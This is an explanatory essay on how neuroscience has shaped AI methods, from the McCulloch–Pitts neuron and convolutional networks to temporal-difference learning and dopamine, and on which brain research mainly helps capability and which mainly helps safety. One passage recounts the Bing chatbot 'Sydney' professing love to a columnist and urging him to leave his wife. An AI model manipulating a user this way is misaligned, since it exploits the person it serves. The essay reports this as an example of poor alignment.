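# Neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI: when it helps build learning algorithms and when it mainly helps safety

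## What does brain research offer to AI, and why can it be dual-use?

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. According to the rapporteurs of a 2024 workshop at the US National Academies, it originally inspired artificial intelligence (AI). Today's AI models resemble the human brain in some ways and differ from it in others. The brain still interests AI researchers because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. The brain is therefore the only working model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and do nearly any intellectual task that people can.

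The same brain also makes most people care, at least some of the time, about what happens to others. A machine with human abilities and no such concern could be very dangerous, so some researchers study the brain in the hope of making AI safer. A single discovery about the brain may help researchers build AI or make it safer.

### The parts of the brain

The neuron is the basic working cell of the brain. *Brain Basics*, a public guide from the US neurology institute NINDS, describes its three parts: a cell body, branching dendrites that receive messages from other cells, and an axon that carries signals away. Signals pass from one neuron to the next at a synapse. When a signal reaches the end of the axon, the cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and attach to receptors on the neighbouring cell. Some neurotransmitters make that cell more active, and others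 make it less active.

Synapses differ in strength, and their strength can change. Most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes, though some suspect that memories also depend on processes inside the cell. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, have a rough counterpart in numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training adjusts the weights.

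The brain regions that matter most for what follows include the cortex, the folded outer layer where most of the brain's information processing takes place. It is about as thick as two or three dimes. The hippocampus, deep inside the brain, helps us store and retrieve memories and find our way around. The striatum is part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia, which the Allen Institute's introduction to the brain links to reward, motivation and movement. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, coordinates movement and takes part in learned skills such as playing the piano.

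The hypothalamus is about the size of a pearl. It helps control hunger, waking and emotions such as anger. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps breathing and heartbeat going, and controls some reflexes. These descriptions are greatly simplified, since nearly everything a person does involves several regions at once.

### Four things a finding can reveal

Some kinds of knowledge about how the brain works are much more useful to an engineer than others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes both brains and AI systems by their architecture, their learning rule and their loss function, which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The trained parameters, which result from the learner's experience, belong on this list too.

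A toddler reaches for a glowing ring on the stove, burns a finger, and avoids the ring afterwards. Jerking the hand back is an innate reflex and involves no learning, but the lasting change in behaviour needs explaining.

The architecture is the system's layout, including what kinds of cell it has and which areas send signals to which. Areas at the back of the toddler's cortex process the image of the ring, while the somatosensory cortex, further forward, receives information about temperature and touch. The child can connect the look of the ring with the burn only if both sets of signals reach the same place. A study that traced those pathways would reveal the architecture but not how the connections change.

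The learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or machine changes itself in response to experience. A very simple one, of a kind that psychologists and AI researchers both use, keeps an estimate of how well an action will turn out and corrects it after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose the toddler's estimate for touching the ring starts at 0, a burn counts as −10, and the learning rate is 0.5. One burn moves the estimate to −5, a second to −7.5 and a third to −8.75. With a learning rate of 0.9, a single burn moves it to −9. Faster learning is not always better, because a child who learned this fast from everything would stop touching door handles after one static shock.

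A real brain must also work out that the ring, not the blue saucepan beside it, caused the burn, and that the ring on another stove is just as hot. Nobody thinks one number and one line of arithmetic are enough for all this. A neuroscientist who discovered how the brain does it would have found part of the brain's learning algorithm.

The −10 for a burn comes from the reward function, not the formula. The reward function is the rule that scores how good or bad an outcome is, and so determines what the learner is trained to seek. (A "reward" in this technical sense can be negative.) If the toddler's reward function gave +10 for a burn, the same learning algorithm would produce a child who sought out hot stoves, just as quickly. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes a human reward function under which pain is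 bad and eating when hungry is good. He places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A loss function is a broader idea than a reward. The toddler's cortex may also learn by predicting what it will see next and correcting its errors. Such an error is a mismatch between the prediction and what the toddler sees, and is neither pleasant nor painful. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain has many such training targets, which differ from region to region and change as the animal develops. This was a hypothesis about the brain's general design, and the paper did not identify most of the individual targets.

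The trained parameters are the connection strengths the learning algorithm produces. After the burn, some synapses in the toddler's brain are stronger or weaker than before, and those changes store the aversion to the stove. Two siblings may have nearly the same architecture, learning algorithm and reward function but different trained parameters, because only one touched the stove. An engineer who copied the burned child's synapses into a machine might get a machine that avoided stoves, but wouldn't learn from the copy alone how to make a machine that learns about irons and campfires.

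Studies do not always yield the kind of knowledge that their subject suggests. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that a detailed map of an adult's cortex would mostly record trained parameters and give only indirect evidence of the learning procedure that produced them. Research on reward needs a similar distinction. Researchers can study how a reward signal changes what the learner knows, which is a question about the learning algorithm, or how the brain calculates the signal, which is a question about the reward function. Byrnes's impression, which he does not support with a count, is that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the learning side.

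### Two meanings of dual-use

The term "dual-use" predates the debate about AI and usually describes knowledge or technology with both peaceful and harmful applications. In neuroscience, it has often referred to work with both medical and military or police uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of drugs that could incapacitate people or aid interrogation, many of which can also serve as anaesthetics or painkillers. *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that funders and regulators who keep to the dual-use framework may be unable to govern the spread of neuroscience.

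Here, a neuroscience finding is dual-use if it can make AI more capable or make it safer. A system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and how reliably it does them. Mineault and colleagues define AI safety as research aimed at systems that are helpful to humanity and not harmful. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with building systems whose behaviour is consistent with human values, intentions and goals.

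An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, illustrates the difference with a chatbot from February 2023. The assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney, told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. It was badly aligned, but it could affect the world only by talking to someone. The same faults would matter far more in a system that can operate computers on its own, so added capability can make an existing safety problem worse.

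Sometimes one improvement can make an AI system both safer and more capable. The same essay describes an image program that correctly recognised a photograph of a chihuahua, but confidently labelled the dog a microwave after someone added noise too faint for a person to notice. People are much harder to fool in this way. If engineers learned why from the visual system and fixed the program, it would be safer to rely on and better at recognising things.

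### Synapses and parental care

Other findings would advance AI capabilities much more than safety. For example, a laboratory might discover exactly how synapses in the cortex change after a surprising event, and this might explain how a toddler can learn from one burn to avoid hot things in general. An engineer could then try the same rule in a household robot, a program that designs drugs or a program that commits fraud. If it worked, each would learn faster, whatever its goal. This might make them somewhat safer, since a machine that needs fewer mistakes to learn will make fewer harmful ones. But it would also make systems more capable when nobody had made their goals safe.

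Another laboratory might discover what makes a mouse care for its pups. Researchers have already found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, which Byrnes cites to support his view that human kindness has similar roots. Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that structures deep in the brain drive mammals towards bonding, parenting and play, but that nobody has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammalian species.

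In the kitchen example, this kind of knowledge is about why the parent lunges across the room to pull the toddler away. A stranger with no concern for the child could know just as well that stoves burn. The parent and the stranger differ in what they find rewarding or painful, and explaining that difference might help an engineer write a reward function that treats harm to other people as bad. Byrnes argues that the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to specify its rewards and penalties, and that a wrong choice would leave it indifferent to human welfare. Nobody yet knows what the right choice would be. Understanding how to produce parental care would probably do little to make a program better at chemistry, which is why this kind of research looks attractive for safety.

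Not every finding about rewards helps safety. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone of the research organisation Convergent Research notes that brains also reward play and exploration, which help young animals learn skills. A machine with a good copy of those drives might simply learn more. The rodent hypothalamus contains cell groups for aggression as well as for parenting. Mineault and colleagues suggest that engineers could screen human reward functions and leave out aggression and the pursuit of power, but someone else could use the same knowledge to include them.

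Knowledge of the brain also might not transfer to AI. According to Marblestone's essay, Byrnes expects AGI to have a brain-like design, but his picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models (the text-trained systems behind current chatbots) are enough to reach AGI without such a design. Even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a machine much more intelligent than people.

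### Effect and intention

Neuroscience is capability-oriented if its main effect on AI is to make systems more capable, and safety-oriented if its main effect is to make their goals or behaviour safer or easier to check. Both terms describe the effects of the research, whatever the researcher intended. Scientists have studied the hunger circuits of the hypothalamus in detail because of obesity, and their work has produced some of the best available knowledge of how an innate drive works. A researcher worried about AI who published a powerful new learning rule would still have done capability-oriented work. When work meant for safety also makes AI more capable, the gain in capability is its spillover. Mineault and colleagues consider spillover when they assess proposals, and prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

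How much a neuroscience finding affects AI depends on what developers already have. Marblestone thinks modern AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, but that the choice of training signals remains deeply underexplored. If he is right, another discovery about synapses may add little to capability. Byrnes doubts that today's language models will become AGI and thinks the cortex's learning algorithms could supply what they lack. On his view, the same discovery would be a large step, and a dangerous one if it came before anyone knew how to build compassion into AI.

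The question is which brain research mainly builds AI, which mainly makes it safer, and whether researchers can advance the safer kind first. Writers on this question fall roughly into three camps. Some think that AI still needs ideas from the brain. The survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) holds that breakthroughs in neuroscience consistently fuel progress in machine learning. Others think that AI can do without such ideas, and cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with huge amounts of computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs, including those modelled on the brain. The third camp, represented by Byrnes, is concerned with the order of discoveries. It wants neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, and especially the origins of human social instincts, well before they understand how the cortex learns. Byrnes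 agrees with the first camp that the brain's learning algorithms could lead to AGI, so he hopes neuroscientists discover them later rather than sooner.

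## Which AI methods came from neuroscience?

People who think AI still needs ideas from the brain often appeal to history. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by a group of neuroscientists and engineers, opens by claiming that AI's major leaps have a common origin in neuroscience. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman examined such claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded instead that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

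Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a method to "come from" neuroscience. A researcher may copy a brain circuit closely or take only a rough idea from it. Sometimes engineers invent a method for their own reasons, and neuroscientists later find something similar in an animal.

### Four tests of influence

Four questions help to show how much an AI method owes to the brain:

- Did the brain finding come first?
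- Did the inventors cite it?
- What exactly carried over from the brain to the program?
- Would engineers probably have found the method anyway?

Nobody can answer the last question with certainty. The best evidence is usually that someone else invented the same method without thinking about brains.

This section distinguishes inspiration, confirmation and direct copying. Inspiration means that a finding about the brain suggested something for engineers to try. Confirmation means that engineers already had the method when neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain. Such a finding may be good evidence about the brain, and it may encourage engineers to keep going. Direct copying means reproducing a measured circuit so closely that a correction to its description would be a reason to change the program.

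AI methods rarely copy the brain directly. One exception is a search method that Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha based on the fruit fly's sense of smell in 2017. In the fly, about 50 types of neuron pass odour signals to some 2,000 cells, each of which samples about six of the inputs, apparently at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5% of the cells. The remaining active cells serve as a tag for the odour, and similar odours get overlapping tags. When the researchers applied the same steps to images, they found similar images more accurately than with a standard method of the same general kind. Their program kept the fly's wiring plan and rough proportions, but it did not become a standard part of AI.

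In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou argues that neuroscience findings are very hard to turn directly into algorithms and that the benefit is often marginal. He thinks AI researchers can get "directional inspirations" from the brain about which problems to tackle, but usually need mathematics and engineering to solve them.

### The artificial neuron

By the 1930s, physiologists knew that a neuron either fires fully or not at all. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts built a mathematical model on this fact. Their artificial neuron counts its active inputs and fires if the count reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes the logical operation "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". An inhibitory input, which prevents firing, lets the neuron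 compute "not". A network of such neurons can compute any combination of these operations.

The discovery of the brain's all-or-nothing signal clearly came first, and McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the brain. Their references don't show this, since all three are works of logic. The signal was textbook knowledge by then, and they saw no need to cite anyone for it.

The model was a drastic simplification. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the original framework was "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. It was still useful to engineers, and not only for building brain-like machines. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC, an early stored-program computer, cited only the paper by McCulloch and Pitts, though few people would now call an ordinary computer brain-inspired. Engineers could also have taken the logic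 from Claude Shannon, who showed in 1937 that circuits of electrical switches could carry out the same operations.

The 1943 model had no practical way to learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, described the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns into categories, and cited Hebb. Hebb's idea was still a hypothesis at the time, and physiologists did not report lasting strengthening of this sort in the hippocampus until 1973. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* traces the same line from McCulloch, Pitts and Hebb to Rosenblatt.

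In its usual modern form, the perceptron's learning rule is:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct answer − given answer) × input

Suppose the perceptron should output 1 when given a picture of a triangle, but outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learning rule adds 0.1 to the weight of every active input (1) and leaves the weights of inactive inputs (0) unchanged. The next time the triangle appears, the unit is closer to its threshold. If the output was already correct, the weights don't change.

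The perceptron rule needs a teacher to supply the right answer, which Hebb's proposal did not include. A Hebbian connection grows stronger whenever the two cells it joins are active together, whether or not the result was correct. Two electrical engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, published a close relative of the perceptron rule in 1960 that came from work on filters that adapt to a signal. Engineers would therefore probably have found the perceptron rule without Hebb.

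The more lasting idea the perceptron took from the brain is a network of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths change with experience. According to an essay in The Transmitter, the changing strength of synapses was central to the development of modern neural networks. It is less clear whether engineers would have thought of this design on their own. They could have reached something like it by stacking statistical models, but the people who built the early networks had brains in mind.

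A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can learn only fairly simple distinctions. Training a network with many layers requires knowing how much each weight contributed to the final error. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general mathematical technique in 1970, in work on rounding errors in computer calculations. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for training neural networks in 1986. Nobody had seen a brain use backpropagation, and neuroscientists still argue about whether the cortex does anything similar. The basic architecture of neural networks came from neuroscience, but the learning algorithm that made them powerful did not.

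### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s, are probably the best example of neuroscience inspiring an AI method. Their history starts with experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in papers published in 1959 and 1962. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats spots and bars of light. Some cells, which they named simple cells, responded best to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to a particular angle, but kept responding when the bar moved a little to one side. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places.

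A row of six pixels shows why this arrangement is useful. If 0 is dark and 1 is bright, the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has an edge in the middle. A detector multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and 1 and adds up the results, which gives 0 where the brightness is even and 1 near the edge. Four such detectors, each starting one pixel after the last, give 0, 1, 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, they give 0, 0, 1, 1. The detectors behave somewhat like simple cells, because each responds to an edge in its own place. Another unit that outputs the largest of the four numbers gives 1 in both cases, so, like a complex cell, it responds to the edge despite the small shift.

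Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network on this principle in 1980 and named it the neocognitron. He alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a feature in one place, with "C-cells", which still responded when the feature shifted slightly. Later layers combined simple features into larger ones, so a cell near the top might respond to a complete numeral. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel, and the letters S and C refer to their simple and complex cells.

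The neocognitron learned without labelled examples. Whichever cell responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened its connections to that pattern. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs combined a similar layout with backpropagation and trained the network to read handwritten digits from US mail. Each feature detector used the same five-by-five grid of weights at every position in the image, so the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5% of the 2,007 test digits.

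LeCun's network took its small local detectors, its tolerance of shifts, and its build-up from simple features to complex ones from research on the cat's visual system. Its learning algorithm came from elsewhere, as did its exact sharing of weights. A synapse in the cortex has no known way of copying its strength to thousands of distant synapses, but a computer can do this easily. Similarly, according to an essay in The Transmitter, the "gates" in LSTMs, an older type of network for handling sequences, use mathematical operations that are easy on digital computers but that biological networks allow less readily.

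Engineers had other reasons to arrive at a similar design. Image-processing programs of the 1960s already slid small grids of numbers over pictures to find edges. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and his colleagues shared weights across time in a speech recogniser, because a consonant sounds much the same early or late in a recording. LeCun and his colleagues wrote in 1998 that the idea of connecting units to small patches of an image went back to the perceptron and arose at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Someone would probably have combined these ideas without Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats, but the first person to do so was following that work and may well have got there years earlier because of it.

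Convolutional networks later helped neuroscientists too. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues compared many of these networks with recordings from neurons in the higher visual areas of monkeys. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the neurons' responses. Engineers had loosely based the design of convolutional networks on the early stages of vision, but the trained networks became some of the best available models of the later stages.

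### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The learning rule in the toddler and stove example corrects the estimate only after the outcome is known. This works badly when the outcome comes much later. A backgammon player who loses after sixty moves learns very little from the result about whether the tenth move was a mistake.

Temporal-difference learning gets round this by comparing one prediction with the next. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation onwards. After every step, it calculates an error:

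δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received on this step, V(now) is the estimate for the situation the learner was in, and V(next) is the estimate for the situation it has reached. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a backgammon player judged a position to be worth 0.5, made a move, and reached a position worth 0.8. Nobody has won yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The player then adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of this error. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(now) rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. The earlier position is now rated slightly higher because it led to a good one. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads backwards from the last moves to the first.

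Temporal-difference learning came mostly from experiments on animal behavior. Psychologists had found that a rat that already knows a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, an effect called blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking by proposing that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Their model treated each trial as a single event. Rich Sutton, who had studied psychology, worked with Andrew Barto to extend the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment, and published the general method in 1988.

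Engineers had already come close to temporal-difference learning without drawing on experiments with rats. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play draughts partly by adjusting its score for a position to match its scores for positions a few moves later. Sutton cited Samuel's program as an early example of the method. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, was using temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program by having it play against itself, and the program came to rival very strong human players.

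None of this depended on dopamine, a neurotransmitter that a small group of midbrain cells sends to much of the brain. Around the same time, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues were recording from these cells in monkeys that received drops of fruit juice. The cells fired in a burst when a drop came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice itself had little effect. If no juice followed the cue, the cells fired less than usual at about the time it should have come.

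In 1997 Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. In the simplified version below, a drop of juice is worth 1 and arrives one step after the cue. The monkey can't predict the cue, so its estimate just before the cue stays at 0. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| What happens | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine cells |
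|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Cue appears, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Little change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The last row is the most striking because the cell's firing dips when nothing happens that the monkey could see, hear or taste. A cell that only responded to juice would not change its firing. The dip suggests that the brain predicts both that the juice will come and roughly when.

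In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues used the blocking effect to test more directly whether animals learn from the dopamine signal, since a match between firing patterns and a formula does not prove that they do. They trained rats to expect sugar after one cue, then added a second cue, which rats would normally learn little about. When the researchers activated the dopamine cells as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. This is what should happen if dopamine signals that something was better than expected.

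The theory still has problems. Dopamine cells fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing rate cannot fall far below normal, which makes a large disappointment hard to tell from a moderate one. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice is better explained by a different account, in which animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk rightly compares only "some" dopamine responses to prediction errors. Even if the theory is right, it does not explain how the brain computes r.

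Here, neuroscience confirmed an idea that AI researchers already had. Behavioural psychology inspired the algorithm, which worked in a game-playing program before anyone used it to explain the recordings. That explanation gave neuroscientists a theory of dopamine and gave AI researchers some reassurance that they were working on a principle that evolution had also found.

### Experience replay

Experience replay lets a program learn more from the same events. The program stores each experience as a short record of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. Later it draws on these records and learns from them again, as if the events had just happened.

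Long-Ji Lin, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, described experience replay in the early 1990s and tested it on simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid enemies. His reasons were practical. A program that learns by trial and error wastes experience if it uses each event only once. Some events are also rare or harmful, such as a collision that damages a robot, so it is better for the program to learn repeatedly from one collision than to go through more of them.

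The brain research developed separately. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in particular places. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that cells that were active while a rat was awake were also more active in later sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from many cells at once and found that cells that fired together during exploration tended to fire together again during sleep. This was much better evidence that the brain replays experiences, and it came two years after Lin's main paper.

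DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari video games used both techniques, training a convolutional network with a version of temporal-difference learning. The program received only the screen image and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Successive frames of a video game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order may adapt to the latest scene and forget what it had learned about others. So the program stored its most recent million frames and trained on small random batches of them.

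The 2013 paper credits Lin for replay. DeepMind's better-known 2015 version, published in *Nature*, uses the same basic technique but describes it as "biologically inspired" and cites research on the hippocampus as well as Lin.

Knowing about replay in rats may still have persuaded DeepMind's team that a twenty-year-old technique was worth trying on a hard problem. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, did his doctorate on memory and the hippocampus. Marblestone recalls in Asterisk that Hassabis used to give talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", and describes the Atari program as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning. But Lin's papers already contained the technique, and the need to break up near-identical frames was an engineering reason to use it.

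The program's replay also differed from a rat's. Cells in the hippocampus often fire in the order of the original journey, or in reverse, but many times faster, whereas the Atari program replayed single steps at random. In 2015 Tom Schaul and his colleagues at DeepMind made the selection less random by replaying experiences with large prediction errors more often. They mentioned evidence that rats also replay some experiences more than others, but they built on a 1993 engineering method that ranked updates similarly, too. Three years later, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used ideas from reinforcement learning to explain replay in rats. They proposed that the hippocampus favours the memories that would most improve the animal's next decisions, and showed that this could account for many of the known patterns of replay. Because ideas moved in both directions, it is hard to say which field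 borrowed from the other.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

The order of events is much clearer for distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible future scores. An ordinary temporal-difference learner keeps only the average reward it expects in each situation, so it cannot tell a certain 5 points from a coin toss that gives either 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind trained a program to estimate, for each action, the probabilities of 51 possible scores, from low to high. It did much better on Atari games than the same kind of program did using averages. The researchers argued for the method with mathematics and game scores, and they drew on earlier theoretical work about risk rather than starting from a finding about dopamine.

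Dabney then joined neuroscientists, including Naoshige Uchida of Harvard, to ask whether the brain might do something similar. They knew it could do so simply, if some cells learned more from good surprises and others learned more from bad ones. In the coin-toss example, a cell that raises its prediction by 0.3 of any good surprise and lowers it by 0.1 of any bad one will settle around 7.5, because there a win raises the prediction by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. A pessimistic cell with the two rates swapped will settle around 2.5.

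If the animal now receives 5 points, the optimistic cell signals that the reward was 2.5 points lower than it predicted, and the pessimistic cell signals that it was 2.5 points higher. If the reward had always been 5, both cells would have learned to predict 5 and neither would react. A population of such cells, from very pessimistic to very optimistic, can therefore record how widely the rewards vary. Under the older theory, all the cells should make the same prediction, so they should all switch from signaling "lower than predicted" to "higher than predicted" at the same size of reward.

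In 2020 Dabney and his colleagues tested this on recordings of dopamine cells in mice that had received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random. The cells differed in how much water made them fire more than usual rather than less, so the same drop could increase firing in some and reduce it in others. Cells that needed a larger reward to fire more than usual also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicted. From the cells' responses, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received.

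Dopamine cells might vary for other reasons, and the recordings did not show that the mice used this information when they made choices. But the theory, which came from AI, gave neuroscientists a fairly specific prediction to test in cells they had studied for decades, and the recordings matched it.

### Measuring the flow of ideas

A handful of famous cases may not be typical, so some researchers have counted citations instead. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications and their references, to measure how AI papers cited other fields, and how those fields cited AI, from 1950 onwards. AI researchers came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, while the role of industrial laboratories grew. Psychology and cognitive science overlap with neuroscience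 but are distinct from it, so this result is only indirect evidence about neuroscience's influence on AI.

In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, describes his citation analysis, which found that the connection between the two fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. AI contributes mostly tools to neuroscience, and much of what neuroscience contributes to AI is classical concepts. Duarte also thinks that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements draws surprisingly little on neuroscience. This fits the cases above, in which the ideas that most clearly came from the brain are also the oldest.

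AI tools come into neuroscience with researchers who already know how to use them. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023), a study of citations and co-authorship, describes AI research as a specialty within neuroscience that draws on a different mix of disciplines from the rest of the field. Researchers who had moved in from technical subjects contributed much more to it than trained neuroscientists, who came mainly from biomedical and clinical areas and each published only a few papers that used AI.

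The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section ran two replies to Duarte. One pointed to the rising absolute number of AI papers that draw on neuroscience, but their share of all AI papers could still be falling. In an invented example, if such papers went from 100 out of 1,000 to 500 out of 20,000, their number would grow fivefold while their share fell from 10% to 2.5%. The share is a better measure of how much the field as a whole depends on ideas from the brain, though the number better reflects how many of those ideas AI researchers are trying.

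The other reply argued that citation counts may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposed tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The histories of individual methods partly support this. McCulloch and Pitts built their model on a fact about neurons but cited only logicians. Counts can also overestimate the influence. The 2015 Atari paper added references on the hippocampus to a technique the team had already taken from Lin. Counts would also miss what Hassabis had learned about memory before he founded DeepMind.

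## Does AGI still depend on ideas from the brain?

The brain's influence on early AI doesn't settle whether developers still need ideas from it. Engineers may already have taken the few ideas they needed, or they may be approaching a problem that only brains have solved. People in this debate disagree about whether today's methods, with more computing power and ordinary engineering, will be enough for AGI. Few of them think AGI requires a detailed copy of a brain.

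### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then a simpler program that made better use of faster computers overtook it. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue outperformed programs that tried to capture how masters think, and it beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical programs that learned from recordings beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

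Suppose a hand-made design helps as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, but gains nothing from further increases. If the price of computing halves every two years, a simpler rival that can use the extra power catches up on the same budget in under seven years, then pulls ahead. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI on digital computers advances with Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while neuroscience advances slowly.

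The bitter lesson is weaker evidence against brain research than people often assume. Sutton objected to building people's conclusions about how they think into programs. A learning algorithm based on the cortex would be a general method, and it might improve with more computing power as today's methods do. Sutton's essay counts convolutional networks, which were inspired by research on the cat's visual system, among the successful methods.

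Sutton also doubts that language models are the way to AGI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people wrote instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

### Transformers

The history of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is better evidence that AI can advance without neuroscience. Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 for translating text. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the other tokens are and adds information from each in proportion to its relevance. In "the cat left the kitchen because it was hungry", a trained network might add a lot of information from "cat" to "it" and only a little from "kitchen".

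Researchers call this operation attention, a word from psychology, but the technique came from an engineering problem. Early neural translation programs encoded each sentence as one list of numbers of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and his colleagues let their program look back at the original words instead. Transformers then replaced recurrent networks, which read one token after another and carry a running memory, arguably more as a brain does. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips much better. Transformers still consist largely of simple units with adjustable connections, so what they take from the brain is mostly the older idea from McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt.

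Even strong supporters of brain-inspired AI accept much of this. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) called for investment in basic research at the border of neuroscience and AI to speed up AI. Its 27 signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The following month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which uses a transformer. In a 2024 interview for Brain Inspired, *BI 198 Tony Zador*, Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, described transformers as almost a counterexample to the successes of brain-inspired AI.

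### Progress on unfamiliar tasks

Sceptics could reply that language models do well only on problems like those in their training data. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a harder test made up of small game-like worlds that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win without wasting moves. People can solve every world in the test.

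The best AI score reported in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was only 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives Astra 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness.

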